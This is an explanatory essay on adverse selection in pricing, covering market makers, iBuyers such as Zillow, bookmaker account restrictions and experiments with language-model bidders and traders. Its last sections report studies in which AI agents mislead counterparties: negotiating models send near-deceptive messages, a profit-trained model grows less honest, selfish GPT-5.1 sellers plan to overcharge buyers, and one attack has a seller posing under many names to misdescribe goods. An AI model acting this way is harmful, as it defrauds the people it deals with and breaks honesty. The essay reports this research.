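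Several of the researchers have ties to the industry. Moallemi advises Paradigm, and Roughgarden is head of research at a16z Crypto. Both are venture capital firms that invest in automated market makers. A gift from the blockchain company Gnosis partly supported Milionis.

### What a price record can measure

Traders often judge a trade by its "markout", the difference between its price and the market price a short time later. A dealer can add up the markouts on all his trades and see how the total changes when he alters his policy.

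A trading record may not show which traders are informed. Over a few seconds, the price is almost as likely to move against a trader as in his favour, even if he is informed, so the share of trades with a favourable markout hardly depends on how many traders are informed. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* therefore tests a range of values for the share of informed traders instead of relying on one estimate.

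A chatbot operator has no equivalent of the later market price. Trading records can show how people exploit a fixed policy and how well different defences work, but an operator deciding whether to refuse also needs a value for the harm *H*, which these records can't provide. Insurance claims are closer to trades, at least when a later investigation establishes what the insurer should have paid.

### Repricing against screening

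A dealer can lose less to informed traders by repricing more often or by screening them out. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* compares these defences on one scale. In its model, the dealer centres his quote on the current exchange price and must honour it until the next update. Informed traders see the new exchange price just before that update and trade if the price has moved by more than the dealer's margin.

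The study compares two hypothetical dealers. One reprices every second and screens nobody. The other reprices every twelve seconds, the usual interval between blocks on the Ethereum blockchain. The question is what share of informed trades the slower dealer must reject to break even at the same margin as the faster one.

If informed traders are rare, both margins are close to zero, and the share of informed trades the slower dealer must screen out depends on the average size of price moves in either direction. On the exchange Binance, from June to August 2026, ether's price moved by an average of 0.292 basis points over one second and 1.880 over twelve. The slower dealer must therefore screen out 1 − 0.292/1.880, or 84.5%, of informed trades. A Gaussian model, in which price changes follow a bell curve, gives only 71.1%.

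The difference arises mainly because real prices move in bursts. The price did not change in 73% of seconds. If a price moves constantly, its rises and falls partly cancel out, so its average move over twelve seconds is only about 3.5 times its average move over one second. Occasional jumps cancel out less, and a twelve-second quote is exposed to twelve times as many of them as a one-second quote. The third row of the table shows the results for a price with a one-in-twelve chance each second of jumping by a fixed amount, up or down.

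| How the price moves | Average twelve-second move, as a multiple of the one-second move | Informed trades the slower dealer must screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly (Gaussian) | 3.5 | 71.1% |
| As on Binance | 6.4 | 84.5% |
| In occasional jumps | 8.2 | 88% |
| In jumps so rare that two never fall within twelve seconds | 12 | 92% |

Large, rare moves also affect how wide the margin should be. A dealer with a wide margin loses money only on moves that exceed it, so the tails of the distribution matter more to him than typical moves. If 10% of potential trades are informed, the slower dealer needs a margin of 0.19 basis points without screening, less than the 0.24 the Gaussian model gives. If 90% are informed, he needs 3.82, more than the Gaussian 3.36. An operator that knows only the standard deviation of its errors could therefore set its margin too wide or too narrow.

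The study also examined 1.7 million trades in four pools that exchange ether for digital dollars. When ether's price was trending, traders who followed the trend got a better deal than those who traded against it, by 11.1 basis points on average. They did better in all four pools, as expected if traders were exploiting outdated prices.

Ethereum sometimes misses a block for reasons unrelated to the market, leaving the pools' prices unchanged for 24 or 36 seconds. The researchers used these delays to estimate that the gap between the exchange price and a stale quote grows roughly with the square root of the waiting time.

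Screening in the model costs nothing and never rejects a benign trader, so it works better than it would in practice. However, a screen that caught the most damaging trades first might not need to reject as many. When both dealers reprice every second, screening out a quarter of informed trades lowers the margin by less than a quarter (18% in one case), because a lower margin makes more informed trades worthwhile.

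The model also assumes that faster repricing does not change who trades. But in an earlier simulation of one-second updates on Ethereum, run by five of the study's seven authors, the number of arbitrage trades between pools and exchanges rose by 535%. The 84.5% figure therefore doesn't show what a real switch to faster updates would save. An operator that offers prices for houses could still use the method by comparing how far values typically move during a one-day offer and a one-week offer.

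### When some of the capital can leave

In July 2025, Base, a blockchain operated by the exchange company Coinbase, began processing trades every 200 milliseconds instead of every two seconds. In *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain*, Jia and Yu (2026) compared an ether pool on Base with a similar one on Arbitrum, both before and after the change. Arbitrum is a blockchain whose speed stayed the same.

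The Base pool's price then followed the exchange price more closely, relative to the pool on Arbitrum. Arbitrageurs on Base also took less from the pool, about $7,200 a day instead of $10,200. But relative to Arbitrum, the pool became about 19% shallower and its trading volume fell by about 18%. The cost of trading about one ether, before the pool's fee, rose from 0.17 to 0.25 basis points.

Jia and Yu attribute this to active providers, who withdraw their assets when the price becomes stale and return them after the arbitrage trade. A withdrawal is a transaction that must wait for a block, and if an arbitrage trade is waiting for the same block, the higher bidder usually goes first. When the whole pool stands to lose 100, arbitrageurs will bid up to 100, but a provider with a tenth of the pool will bid at most 10 to withdraw. Faster blocks give the withdrawal a better chance of going through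 in an earlier block, where it doesn't have to outbid anyone.

Suppose an active provider and a group of passive ones each supply half of a pool. Benign traders pay 100 in fees, and arbitrageurs would take 50 from each half, so both sides break even. If the active provider avoids half of her losses without missing any fees, she makes 25, which gives her a reason to add capital. If she doubles her capital, she collects two-thirds of the fees, and the passive providers earn about 33 while still losing 50, so some of them will leave.

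The record on Base fits this account. Jia and Yu measured the share of the active provider's trading in which the price gap against her exceeded the pool's fee. That share fell from 62.9% to 47.5%, while the share for the whole pool fell from 83.0% to 76.5%. She also substantially increased her capital, and her average profit rose from about $9 to $652 a day. But she was the only provider on Base who met Jia and Yu's definition of active, so her results may reflect her own skill or strategy as well as the change in speed.

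The researchers' model predicts that liquidity is greatest at an intermediate speed, though the data do not show what that speed is. A grant from Flashbots, which develops systems for ordering blockchain transactions, helped fund the work. The question now matters beyond cryptocurrencies because US regulators issued temporary exemptions in September 2026 that let tokens representing US stocks trade in automated pools.

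A similar problem could arise when several insurers jointly cover the claims that one AI system approves. If one insurer can spot a wave of false claims coming and suspend its participation in time, it keeps its share of the ordinary premiums while the others pay for the fraud. Requiring every insurer to give the same notice before leaving would limit this, but would also stop the better-informed insurer from protecting itself.

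### Changing the fee or the amount on offer

Newer pools can charge a fee that varies under a published rule, so the policy stays fixed while the margin changes. A higher fee brings in more per benign trade but drives some benign traders away. It also discourages arbitrage, because arbitrageurs trade only when the price gap exceeds the fee. The earlier calculation, in which benign traders had to exchange 10% of the pool's value each day, left out this effect on arbitrage.

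Ghasemlu (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers*, includes it by using a formula from later work by Milionis and colleagues. The share of the loss that remains is approximately

1 / (1 + *f* √(2*λ*/*v*)),

where *f* is the fee, *λ* is the number of blocks per day and *v* is the daily variance. With a 0.3% fee, 7,200 blocks a day and 5% volatility, about 12% of the loss remains. The pool then loses about 0.4 basis points a day instead of 3.1, and benign trades worth about 1.3% of its value cover the cost. With a block every second, only about 4% of the original loss remains.

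Ghasemlu proves that the best fee in this model rises with volatility, and that a constant fee is best when volatility is constant. In simulations where volatility varied, the fee that adjusted to it always did at least as well as the best constant fee, but the gain was modest.

In *Optimal Dynamic Fees in Automated Market Makers*, Baggiani, Herdegen and Sánchez-Betancourt (2026) report that their dynamic fee rule earned significantly more revenue than constant fees in their simulations. The rule can charge buyers and sellers different fees, and it adjusts them to the gap between the pool's price and the exchange's. It sometimes raises fees to deter arbitrageurs and sometimes lowers them to attract benign traders. Occasionally a fee is negative, so the pool pays people to trade in one direction.

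The simulations differ too much to compare their gains directly. Separate fees for buyers and sellers let a pool respond to the direction of its error, whereas a single fee tied to volatility reflects only the error's likely size. Oberle and colleagues' dealers likewise gained more from following the direction of a rival's quotes than from widening their own. Baggiani and colleagues find that the best fee becomes constant when the market price forms in the pool itself. An AI operator with no outside price to consult may be closer to that case.

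A pool can also limit how much it trades at a stale price. *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (Ko and Jeong, 2026) proposes a pool that makes only a fixed share of its assets available in each block. Suppose the share is half and the price of ether again jumps from $2,000 to $2,100. In the first block, arbitrageurs can trade against only half the pool, so their trades close about half the gap between the pool's overall price and the exchange price. The next block starts with a smaller gap, so arbitrageurs make less on each ether they buy. If the exchange price stays at $2,100, they eventually take about $81, compared with $122 from an ordinary pool.

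The drawback is that the pool's price differs from the market price for longer, and its mix of assets drifts from the intended one. Benign traders also pay more for large purchases because less liquidity is available in each block. Ko and Jeong propose a way to choose the share that balances the smaller loss against the drift.

The limit works because it applies to all traders together. If the pool reset its available share after every trade, an arbitrageur could split his order into tiny pieces and get the same prices as in an ordinary pool. Similarly, a cap on the total an AI operator pays out per hour for one type of claim would hold no matter how many accounts a fraudster opened. But a burst of false claims could use up the cap and delay payments to honest claimants.

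### Races on ordinary exchanges

A dealer on a stock exchange can cancel a stale quote only until someone trades against it. Most exchanges process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news changes a share's value, the dealer sends a cancellation while many other firms send orders to trade at the old price. Even if the dealer is as fast as each of them, one of their orders often arrives first.

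Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used message records from the London Stock Exchange, which also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The researchers could therefore identify races from clusters of messages in which some firms succeeded and others arrived too late. For a typical large stock, they found about one race a minute, often decided by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

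According to the summary in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, races made up about 20% of trading volume in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. They added about half a basis point to the cost of trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. That is about a third of the effective spread, which measures what traders pay relative to the midpoint between the bid and the ask. Each race is worth little, but dealers pass the cost on to everyone who trades with them.

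Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, collecting orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then filling them together at a single price. A dealer who is a few microseconds slower than his rivals would usually still have time to cancel before the auction. Suppose he does not, and is still offering a share at 100 after its value has risen to 101. In continuous trading the fastest firm would buy it at 100, but in an auction the other firms would have to compete on price and would bid it up close to 101, so the dealer would lose almost nothing.

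Blockchains also process trades in batches, but an ordinary automated pool executes the trades in each batch one at a time. Arbitrageurs therefore bid to go first, and their bids go to whoever orders the transactions instead of to the liquidity providers. In Jia and Yu's data, blockchain fees were equal to 56% of gross arbitrage profits on Base before the change in speed and 12% afterwards. A batch auction needs a single price for all trades in the batch, as well as a pause between batches.

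Exchanges have a reason to resist this change because they earn money by selling faster connections. A short wait also inconveniences benign customers, though for many AI services a delay of seconds or even hours would matter little. An operator that pays claims could collect a day's claims before paying any, which would also let it look for the near-copies that Goldwasser and colleagues' method detects.

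### Last look

Many currency dealers reserve a right called "last look". When a client responds to a quote with an order, the dealer sees what the client wants and then has a short time, often a fraction of a second, to accept or reject it. The pools in the October study lack this right and must fill any order that satisfies their formula.

Dealers defend the practice by arguing that they show the same quote on many platforms at once. A client could accept it on ten of them simultaneously and leave the dealer with ten times the intended position. The quote may also go stale before the order arrives. If dealers had to honour every order, they would need wider margins, and benign clients would pay for the dealers' protection against the fastest traders.

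Clients complain that the dealer can wait to see where the price goes before deciding on an order. Suppose a client wants to buy, and while the dealer decides, the market price has a 10% chance of rising by 3 and a 10% chance of falling by 3. If the dealer rejects the order only after a rise, the client must try again at a price 3 higher, which costs her 0.3 on average. If he also rejects it after a fall, she can buy at a price 3 lower, and the two effects cancel out. Rejecting after both moves still protects the dealer from informed buyers, who order mainly when the price is about to rise, so he doesn't need to take advantage of benign clients to get that protection.

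In 2015, New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $150 million over its use of last look. The bank's systems had held orders briefly and rejected those that became unprofitable for the bank, and staff gave vague answers when clients asked why. Under the FX Global Code, a voluntary code for the currency industry, dealers should now use last look only to check that an order is valid and its price is still current. They should also disclose how price changes in either direction affect whether they accept an order, and should not trade on what the order reveals while they decide.

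Last look makes a dealer's quote conditional, but he can commit to the conditions. If he publishes his rule for rejecting orders, a client can compare her rejected orders with later market prices to see whether he applies the rule to price moves in his favour as well as those against him. An AI operator that checks requests before honouring a quoted price could publish a similar rule and let an auditor inspect the rejections.

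## Records from house buying and betting

A company that buys houses has no market price to consult, unlike a currency dealer, who can look one up before deciding whether to fill an order. The company finds out what a house was worth only when it resells the house, often months later, and the seller may have lived there for years.

Since 2014, several American companies, known as iBuyers, have used valuation software to make cash offers for houses, often within hours. They have included Opendoor, Offerpad, Redfin and the property website Zillow, whose buying business was called Zillow Offers. The software can consider a house's size, age and location, but it can easily miss a bad smell, noisy neighbours or a fine view. The owner knows about these things, and can also ask an estate agent what the house would fetch and accept the company's offer only if it is higher.

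Benign sellers, by contrast, may accept a lower price to avoid a slow sale, for example because they are about to start a job in another city.

### Which houses iBuyers buy

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) uses property records from 2013 to 2018 for Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta. Houses listed in the usual way took an average of 91 days to sell. iBuyers paid about 3.6% (about $9,000) less than other buyers paid for similar houses nearby, and resold for about 1.6% more than other sellers got. They also charged sellers a fee of 6.5% to 7.5%, slightly more than an estate agent's.

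Most sellers probably accepted the discount in order to sell quickly, just as liquidity traders pay a dealer's margin. If the discount had instead reflected hidden faults, the houses should also have resold for less than similar houses, since iBuyers rarely renovated.

iBuyers were selective about what they bought. Buchak and colleagues used sales from before the companies existed to work out which kinds of house a simple pricing formula values badly. Even in areas where they were active, iBuyers bought none of the hardest quarter to price. They also avoided houses with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months.

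iBuyers earned less on the harder-to-price houses they did buy, which is the study's best evidence of adverse selection. If owners accepted offers regardless of the software's mistakes, its overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, and hard-to-price houses would be riskier but no less profitable on average.

A small valuation error can ruin the business. Suppose a company values a group of houses at $300,000 each and offers $289,200, a discount of 3.6%. Half the houses are worth $6,000 more than the valuation and half $6,000 less, and the owners know which. Owners in a hurry will give up as much as $20,000 for a quick sale, and the others will give up nothing. Every owner in a hurry sells, nobody else does, and the company makes an average of $10,800 per house before costs.

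Now suppose the error is $15,000, or 5%. Owners of the better houses would have to give up $25,800, so even those in a hurry refuse. All owners of the worse houses accept, including those in no hurry, because the offer is $4,200 more than their houses are worth. The company loses that amount on every purchase. It could cut its offer to $275,000 and make $10,000 on each of the worse houses whose owners are in a hurry, but it would still buy none of the better houses, which are half its market.

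In an article for Columbia Business School, Tomasz Piskorski, a co-author of the study, similarly puts the danger point at an error just above 5% of a house's value. That figure comes from a model he and his colleagues fitted to the property records. In the model, iBuyers have about 5% of the market, but their share would fall to just over 1% if they could not tell good houses from bad. Taking ten more days to complete each purchase would cut it to below 1%, because benign sellers are paying for speed. A longer inspection can therefore lose an iBuyer more business than the better information justifies.

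The model also predicts trouble for the iBuyer when ordinary sales are quick. If listed houses sell in about 30 days instead of 90, few owners of good houses will accept a discount to save time. As a result, about 80% of the houses that the iBuyer judges sound and buys turn out to need repairs.

### Zillow's withdrawal

In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its staff. Zillow (2021) reported writing down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 houses in that quarter and sold only 3,032. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each house bought. Piskorski puts the total losses at nearly $900 million.

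Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to buy. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that it had stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, so it had presumably already agreed to buy these houses. It knew its prices were out of date but still had to pay them, like a dealer held to a stale quote.

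Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company also said the business needed to be very large to make steady profits, and that this scale would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile (ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*). In October it had blamed the pause in buying on a backlog of renovations.

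Buchak and colleagues decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded as it did, but they argue that conditions in 2021 favored adverse selection. In June 2021, the typical listed house had a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Other iBuyers appear to have bought less in late 2021, which was the right response under the model, while Zillow kept expanding.

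A bad forecast would have caused losses even if sellers had known nothing that Zillow didn't. If Zillow expected prices to keep rising quickly and they did not, it overpaid for good and bad houses alike. A third possibility is that it knowingly bid high to reach the size it thought it needed. Zillow bought three times as many houses as it sold, which is consistent with that explanation but also with the renovation backlog and an overly optimistic forecast.

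Hidden defects alone probably can't account for the loss. In a model that Buchak and colleagues fitted to calmer years, missed repairs cost an iBuyer about $1,490 per house, roughly a twentieth of Zillow's write-down per house. Owners who compared Zillow's offers with an agent's estimate could have caused much larger losses, since a 5% overvaluation of a $400,000 house is worth $20,000 to the seller. The explanations also reinforce one another, because a company that bids too high for any reason makes more offers that owners can profit from accepting.

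Zillow could test the explanations by comparing the houses it bought with those whose owners turned it down.

| Explanation | Houses it bought | Houses whose owners declined |
|---|---|---|
| Bad forecast for the whole market | Sold for less than Zillow's estimate | Sold for less than the estimate, by a similar amount |
| Adverse selection | Sold for less than the estimate | Sold for about the estimate or more |
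| Deliberate overbidding | Sold for about the estimate, but Zillow had paid more than that | Sold for about the estimate |

The published accounts give only total losses, which fit every row. Most likely, a bad forecast and rapid expansion caused much of the damage and adverse selection added to it, but nobody can work out from the public record how much each contributed.

### How the surviving companies buy

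Redfin closed its house-buying business in 2022. Opendoor, now the largest iBuyer, sold more than 11,700 houses in 2025. Late that year, it began expanding from 50 markets to nearly all of the contiguous United States, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with US regulators.

Opendoor had tried to protect itself with a wider margin, or spread. Management said that "arbitrarily increasing spread" had "genuine significant negative consequences", according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025. The annual report links the size of the spread to whether owners of high-quality homes accept. This is the problem in the worked example, where a lower offer drives away the owners the company most wants.

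Opendoor now aims to resell houses faster, which leaves less time for prices to fall before it sells but doesn't protect it from faults the owner concealed. In its first-quarter results, Opendoor (2026) gives a target of 5% to 7% for its contribution margin, which is roughly the share of the sale price left after the direct costs of buying, holding and reselling a house.

Opendoor is also expanding a scheme called "Cash Now, More Later". In its second-quarter results, Opendoor (2026) says that the scheme puts much less capital at risk on each house. If the later payment depends on the resale price, the scheme also counters adverse selection, because an owner who hides a fault bears part of the cost. The scheme would be less useful to a benign seller who needs all the money at once to buy another house.

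Opendoor's chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, says the company "saw the opposite" of the careless valuations and thinner margins that might be expected from such rapid expansion (RISMedia). That is surprising given the earlier finding that iBuyers avoided hard-to-price houses. Better software may explain it, but Opendoor also changed its spread, resale speed and payment scheme over much the same period, so the results do not show which change helped. Opendoor may also still decline to make offers on some houses in the areas it covers.

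Offerpad responded to uncertainty by buying less. Johansen (2026), in *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that the company cut its house purchases when mortgage rates rose quickly in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was $78.1 million, below its forecast of $90 million to $100 million. Cutting back early lost Offerpad some sales, but it avoided buying more houses just as their prices became harder to predict.

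Buchak and colleagues suggest that car dealers have long been more common than house dealers partly because cars are more alike and easier to price. Akerlof's lemons problem is therefore less severe for many used cars than for an unusual house.

### Odds that anyone can read

Bookmakers also publish prices to people who may know more than they do. Suppose two evenly matched tennis players play each other, and a bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on each, so a winning £100 bet returns £190. If customers stake £100 on each player, the bookmaker takes in £200 and pays out £190 whoever wins. If the bookmaker mistakenly offers 2.10 on one player, a £100 bet on that player returns £105 on average, and anyone who notices has a reason to bet.

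Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, showed that noticing overly generous odds does not require any knowledge of sport. They estimated the true chances in football matches from the odds that bookmakers published, rather than trying to forecast better than the bookmakers, and bet when the odds on offer were too generous by that estimate. In the tennis example, they would bet with the bookmaker offering 2.10 because most others offered about 1.90.

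The strategy made money in simulations and then in real betting, until bookmakers restricted the bettors' accounts. The simulations had assumed that bookmakers would keep accepting the bets. Bookmakers commit to their odds only for bets they have accepted. Their full policy also includes a rule, usually unpublished, about whose bets they will take.

### How many accounts bookmakers restrict

*Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025), by the chief executive of Britain's betting regulator, the Gambling Commission, gives figures from some of the largest online bookmakers. They had restricted 643,779 of 14.9 million active accounts, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons. They had limited the stakes on 62% of the restricted accounts and closed 52%, evidently doing both to many of them. Among accounts with limited stakes, 59% could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum.

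About 47% of restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all accounts. These figures imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of winning accounts and 3% of losing ones, so more than nine in ten winning accounts had no restriction. They do not support the conclusion of InGame, a gambling news site, that customers who start winning will probably find their bets limited.

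Many of those winners may have been lucky. Suppose one customer wins 52.5% of his bets at odds of 2.00, for an average profit of 5%, and another wins 47.5%, for an average loss of 5%. After 100 bets, the skilled customer has a 27% chance of being behind, and the unskilled one has the same chance of being ahead. The 51% of restricted accounts that had lost money could therefore belong to skilled customers with bad luck, to benign customers whom the bookmaker misjudged, or to people restricted for some other reason. The figures also count accounts rather than people, and a serious bettor may have several accounts.

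### Refusing winners or learning from them

Bookmakers defend restrictions as a way to manage potential payouts. The currency dealers' argument for last look, that margins would otherwise have to be wider, applies here too. Bettors object that bookmakers advertise odds to everyone but honour them mainly for people likely to lose. Kaunitz and colleagues call the practice discriminatory and the market rigged.

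British law largely favours bookmakers. Rhodes explains that they have no duty to serve everyone, and that discrimination law does not protect successful bettors. But he wants bookmakers to tell customers, before they deposit money, how and why they might face restrictions. In *Free bets and account restrictions (in relation to sports betting)*, the Gambling Commission also tells bookmakers not to enforce a restriction against customers who placed qualifying bets before learning of it. Bookmakers may therefore refuse future business more freely than they may withdraw an offer that a customer has begun to act on.

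Rhodes found that several bookmakers never close accounts for commercial reasons, and that some rely almost entirely on stake limits. A limit lets a bookmaker keep learning from a skilled customer's bets while losing little money on them. Suppose the normal maximum stake is £1,000 and a skilled customer has a 5% advantage. A full-sized bet costs the bookmaker £50 on average, but a £10 bet costs him only 50 pence. If the small bet leads him to correct his odds from 2.10 to 2.00, and other customers then stake £2,000 at the new odds, he saves £100 on average.

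The bookmaker learns this only if he knows which customers are skilled. A very low limit gives them a reason to bet through friends' accounts, much as an informed trader splits a large order. The bookmaker then can't tell their bets from anyone else's. Rhodes worries that restrictions push people towards illegal bookmakers and encourage them to bet through friends' accounts, which also weakens controls against crime.

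The Commission did not publish profits by type of policy, so its figures cannot show whether limits work better than closures. Simply comparing bookmakers would not answer the question either, because they differ in size, customers and appetite for risk. A bookmaker could learn more by leaving a random selection of flagged accounts open with small stakes and recording the results. With bets like those in the example, he would need about 1,100 per customer to reduce the chance of mistaking a skilled customer for an unskilled one to 5%. He could learn faster by comparing the odds each customer took with the odds just before the match began, as a dealer does with markouts.

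## Experiments with language models that buy and sell

A bookmaker who takes a bet from a skilled customer learns that his odds were probably too generous. Before a language model offers a price, it has to account for what acceptance would imply about that price. The most direct evidence on whether models do this comes from auctions, where the winner is often whoever overestimated the item most.

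### The winner's curse

Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, but each has only an estimate of its value. Each estimate can be up to 20 too high or too low, with all errors equally likely. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of four is 12 too high on average, and the highest of seven is 15 too high. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, so each company should work out what the field is worth if it wins, much as a dealer works out what a share is worth if a customer buys it. Companies that skip this step tend to lose money when they win, which economists call the winner's curse.

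In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran auctions of this kind with five language models. Each bidder received the rules and its own estimate, wrote a short plan, and submitted one bid to maximise its expected profit. All bidders in an auction used the same model, and none could learn from earlier auctions. With GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the researchers also varied the number of bidders. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

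| Bidders | First-price: winner's average profit | Winners who made money | Second-price: winner's average profit | Winners who made money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

The models' losses in first-price auctions suggest that they hardly adjusted their bids for the number of rivals. If the estimates had the study's usual error of up to 20 and the bidder with the highest estimate won, winners bid about 9 below their estimates whether they had three rivals or six. To break even, they needed to bid 12 below with three rivals and 15 below with six.

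Some of the loss may have a simpler cause, which is that bidders ignored the range of possible values. The study's items are worth between 20 and 29, but winners of the seven-bidder auctions paid about 30 on average. An estimate of 38 fits every value from 20 to 29 equally well, so a bidder who knew the range and had that estimate should have valued the item at no more than 24.5. Bidders who ignored the range would also lose more as rivals were added, because the highest estimate rises. The auctions can't separate this mistake from a failure to consider what winning implies.

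The newest model in the study, GPT-5-mini from August 2025, provides better evidence. When each bidder knew what the item was worth to it, GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.1% in first-price auctions and 0.2% in second-price auctions. When the item had the same unknown value for everyone, its errors were 30% and 15%. Shah and colleagues scale the errors differently in the two settings, and the last two figures come from only 30 auctions each. Still, the model could do the arithmetic of bidding but went wrong when winning was a sign that it had overestimated the item's value. GPT-4o's errors when the value was unknown were 60% and 41%, and models newer than GPT-5-mini may do better.

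People make this mistake too. According to *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), managers of construction firms, who bid for a living, did no better than students in laboratory auctions. People usually improve with experience, and the curse seems to be worst in markets that are new or have high bidder turnover. GPT-4o did not improve over 15 rounds of simpler auctions, even though it saw the results of earlier rounds. A deployed model that starts each conversation afresh may always be as inexperienced as a new bidder.

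Models also lose money in auctions for reasons unrelated to what rivals know. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small reasoning models a forecast to bid from, which left a problem that a calculator can solve exactly. Most of the loss came after a model had written down the value of the best option. An operator whose model bids badly should rule out this kind of error before blaming better-informed rivals.

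### When knowing less helps

Ignorance can even be an advantage in bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of models haggled over groceries such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they tried again, and if they never agreed, both got nothing.

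The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's limit, meaning the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would take. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and ran 80 negotiations per model in each of four conditions, 1,600 in all. When only one side knew the other's limit, the side that didn't know took more of the gain with all five models, between 58% and 70%. Under standard theory, the informed side should take most of it.

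If a seller will take no less than $1.40 for a bag of rice and a buyer will pay up to $2.80, splitting the gain evenly gives a price of $2.10. The most lopsided result in the study, when the seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know the seller's, corresponds to a price of about $1.82.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the uninformed buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between, say, $1.20 and $2.10, and opens near the bottom. In about two-thirds of the negotiations, the uninformed side's first offer would have meant a loss for the other side, compared with only 5% to 7% when both sides knew everything. The buyer's ignorance works like a commitment to a tough position. Second, the informed side opened more gently and conceded more than it did when both were informed, perhaps because it knew that a deal was possible and settled for one.

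The informed side tried to mislead but gained little from it. Another model, acting as judge, rated its messages at about 1 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful). When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.2 without messages, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half and the uninformed seller's hardly changed, so most of the effect came from the offers rather than the messages.

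This is consistent with the auction results, because the rice is worth $2.80 to the buyer whatever the seller knows. A seller who accepts quickly may reveal that the buyer could have paid less, but not that the rice is bad. The set-up also guaranteed that every deal could benefit both sides, and the same model always played both roles, whereas a company bidding for a house with hidden damp can't rely on either condition.

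A counterparty trained to make money may also behave differently from an off-the-shelf model. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, it got better prices and became less honest. One version of the trained seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, which was what the goods were worth to it. The buyer had access to this limit, so its loss came from bad bargaining rather than missing information.

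### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

A car owner often can't tell whether a repair was necessary, even afterwards. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets of this kind, each with four sellers and four buyers, all played by GPT-5.1. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the seller could tell which. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while a major one cost 6 and fixed both. A fixed problem was worth 10 to the buyer, who could instead get 1.6 by staying out of the market.

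When no rules constrain sellers, a selfish seller will always give the minor treatment and charge for the major one. The minor treatment fixes the buyer's problem half the time, which is worth 5 on average, so he should buy only if the major price is 3 or less. There were 600 one-off markets, 50 for each combination of market rules and instructions to the sellers. In the markets without rules, selfish sellers and those without a stated goal set the major price far above 3, so buyers stayed away and trade collapsed.

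In another set of markets, sellers had to charge for the treatment they gave, so a careful buyer could work out which treatment earned the seller more. Judging by the average prices (rounded), most buyers did not.

| Sellers' instructions | Prices: minor, major | Seller's profit: minor, major | Buyer's expected payoff | Buyers who bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 5, 9 | 3, 3 | 3, if sellers are honest | None |
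| No stated goal | 4, 7 | 2, 1 | 1, if sellers choose what pays best | All |

At prices of 4 and 7, sellers earn more from the minor treatment, so they have a reason to give it to everyone. Buyers still bought, although their expected payoff was below the 1.6 they could have had by staying out. At 5 and 9, sellers gain nothing by choosing the wrong treatment, yet buyers refused. This was lucky, because many of these sellers intended to cheat anyway. In both cases, the buyers seem to have looked at how high the prices were and ignored the incentives they gave sellers.

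When the same agents met for 16 rounds with no rules, prices fell and buyers returned, with almost all taking part from the fourth round. Selfish sellers remained dishonest and still planned to give nearly everyone the minor treatment. Letting buyers recognise individual selfish sellers left the buyers worse off. The four buyers earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 when sellers were anonymous, and would have earned about $102 if all had stayed out. When sellers had no stated goal, recognition raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. Erlei and Meub found that reputation and rules about billing had more consistent benefits in earlier experiments with people.

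Legal liability worked better. When sellers had to fix the problem, every buyer took part, though many sellers still overcharged. Instructing sellers to care about fairness or the total gain also removed most of the fraud, but an operator can't usually write the instructions for the other side.

These failures are closer to moral hazard than to adverse selection, because the seller decides how to treat the buyer after the sale. The market in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) is closer to Akerlof's used-car market. Sellers know the quality of their goods and write the descriptions, while buyers see the description, the price and the seller's reputation. In one attack, a dishonest seller operates under many names, each with its own writing style. Under every name, it offers goods of quality 0.1, worth $5,000 to a buyer, and describes them as much better. Buyers also know the average quality of their past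 purchases, and a buyer who trusted that average more than the descriptions would behave like Akerlof's buyers.

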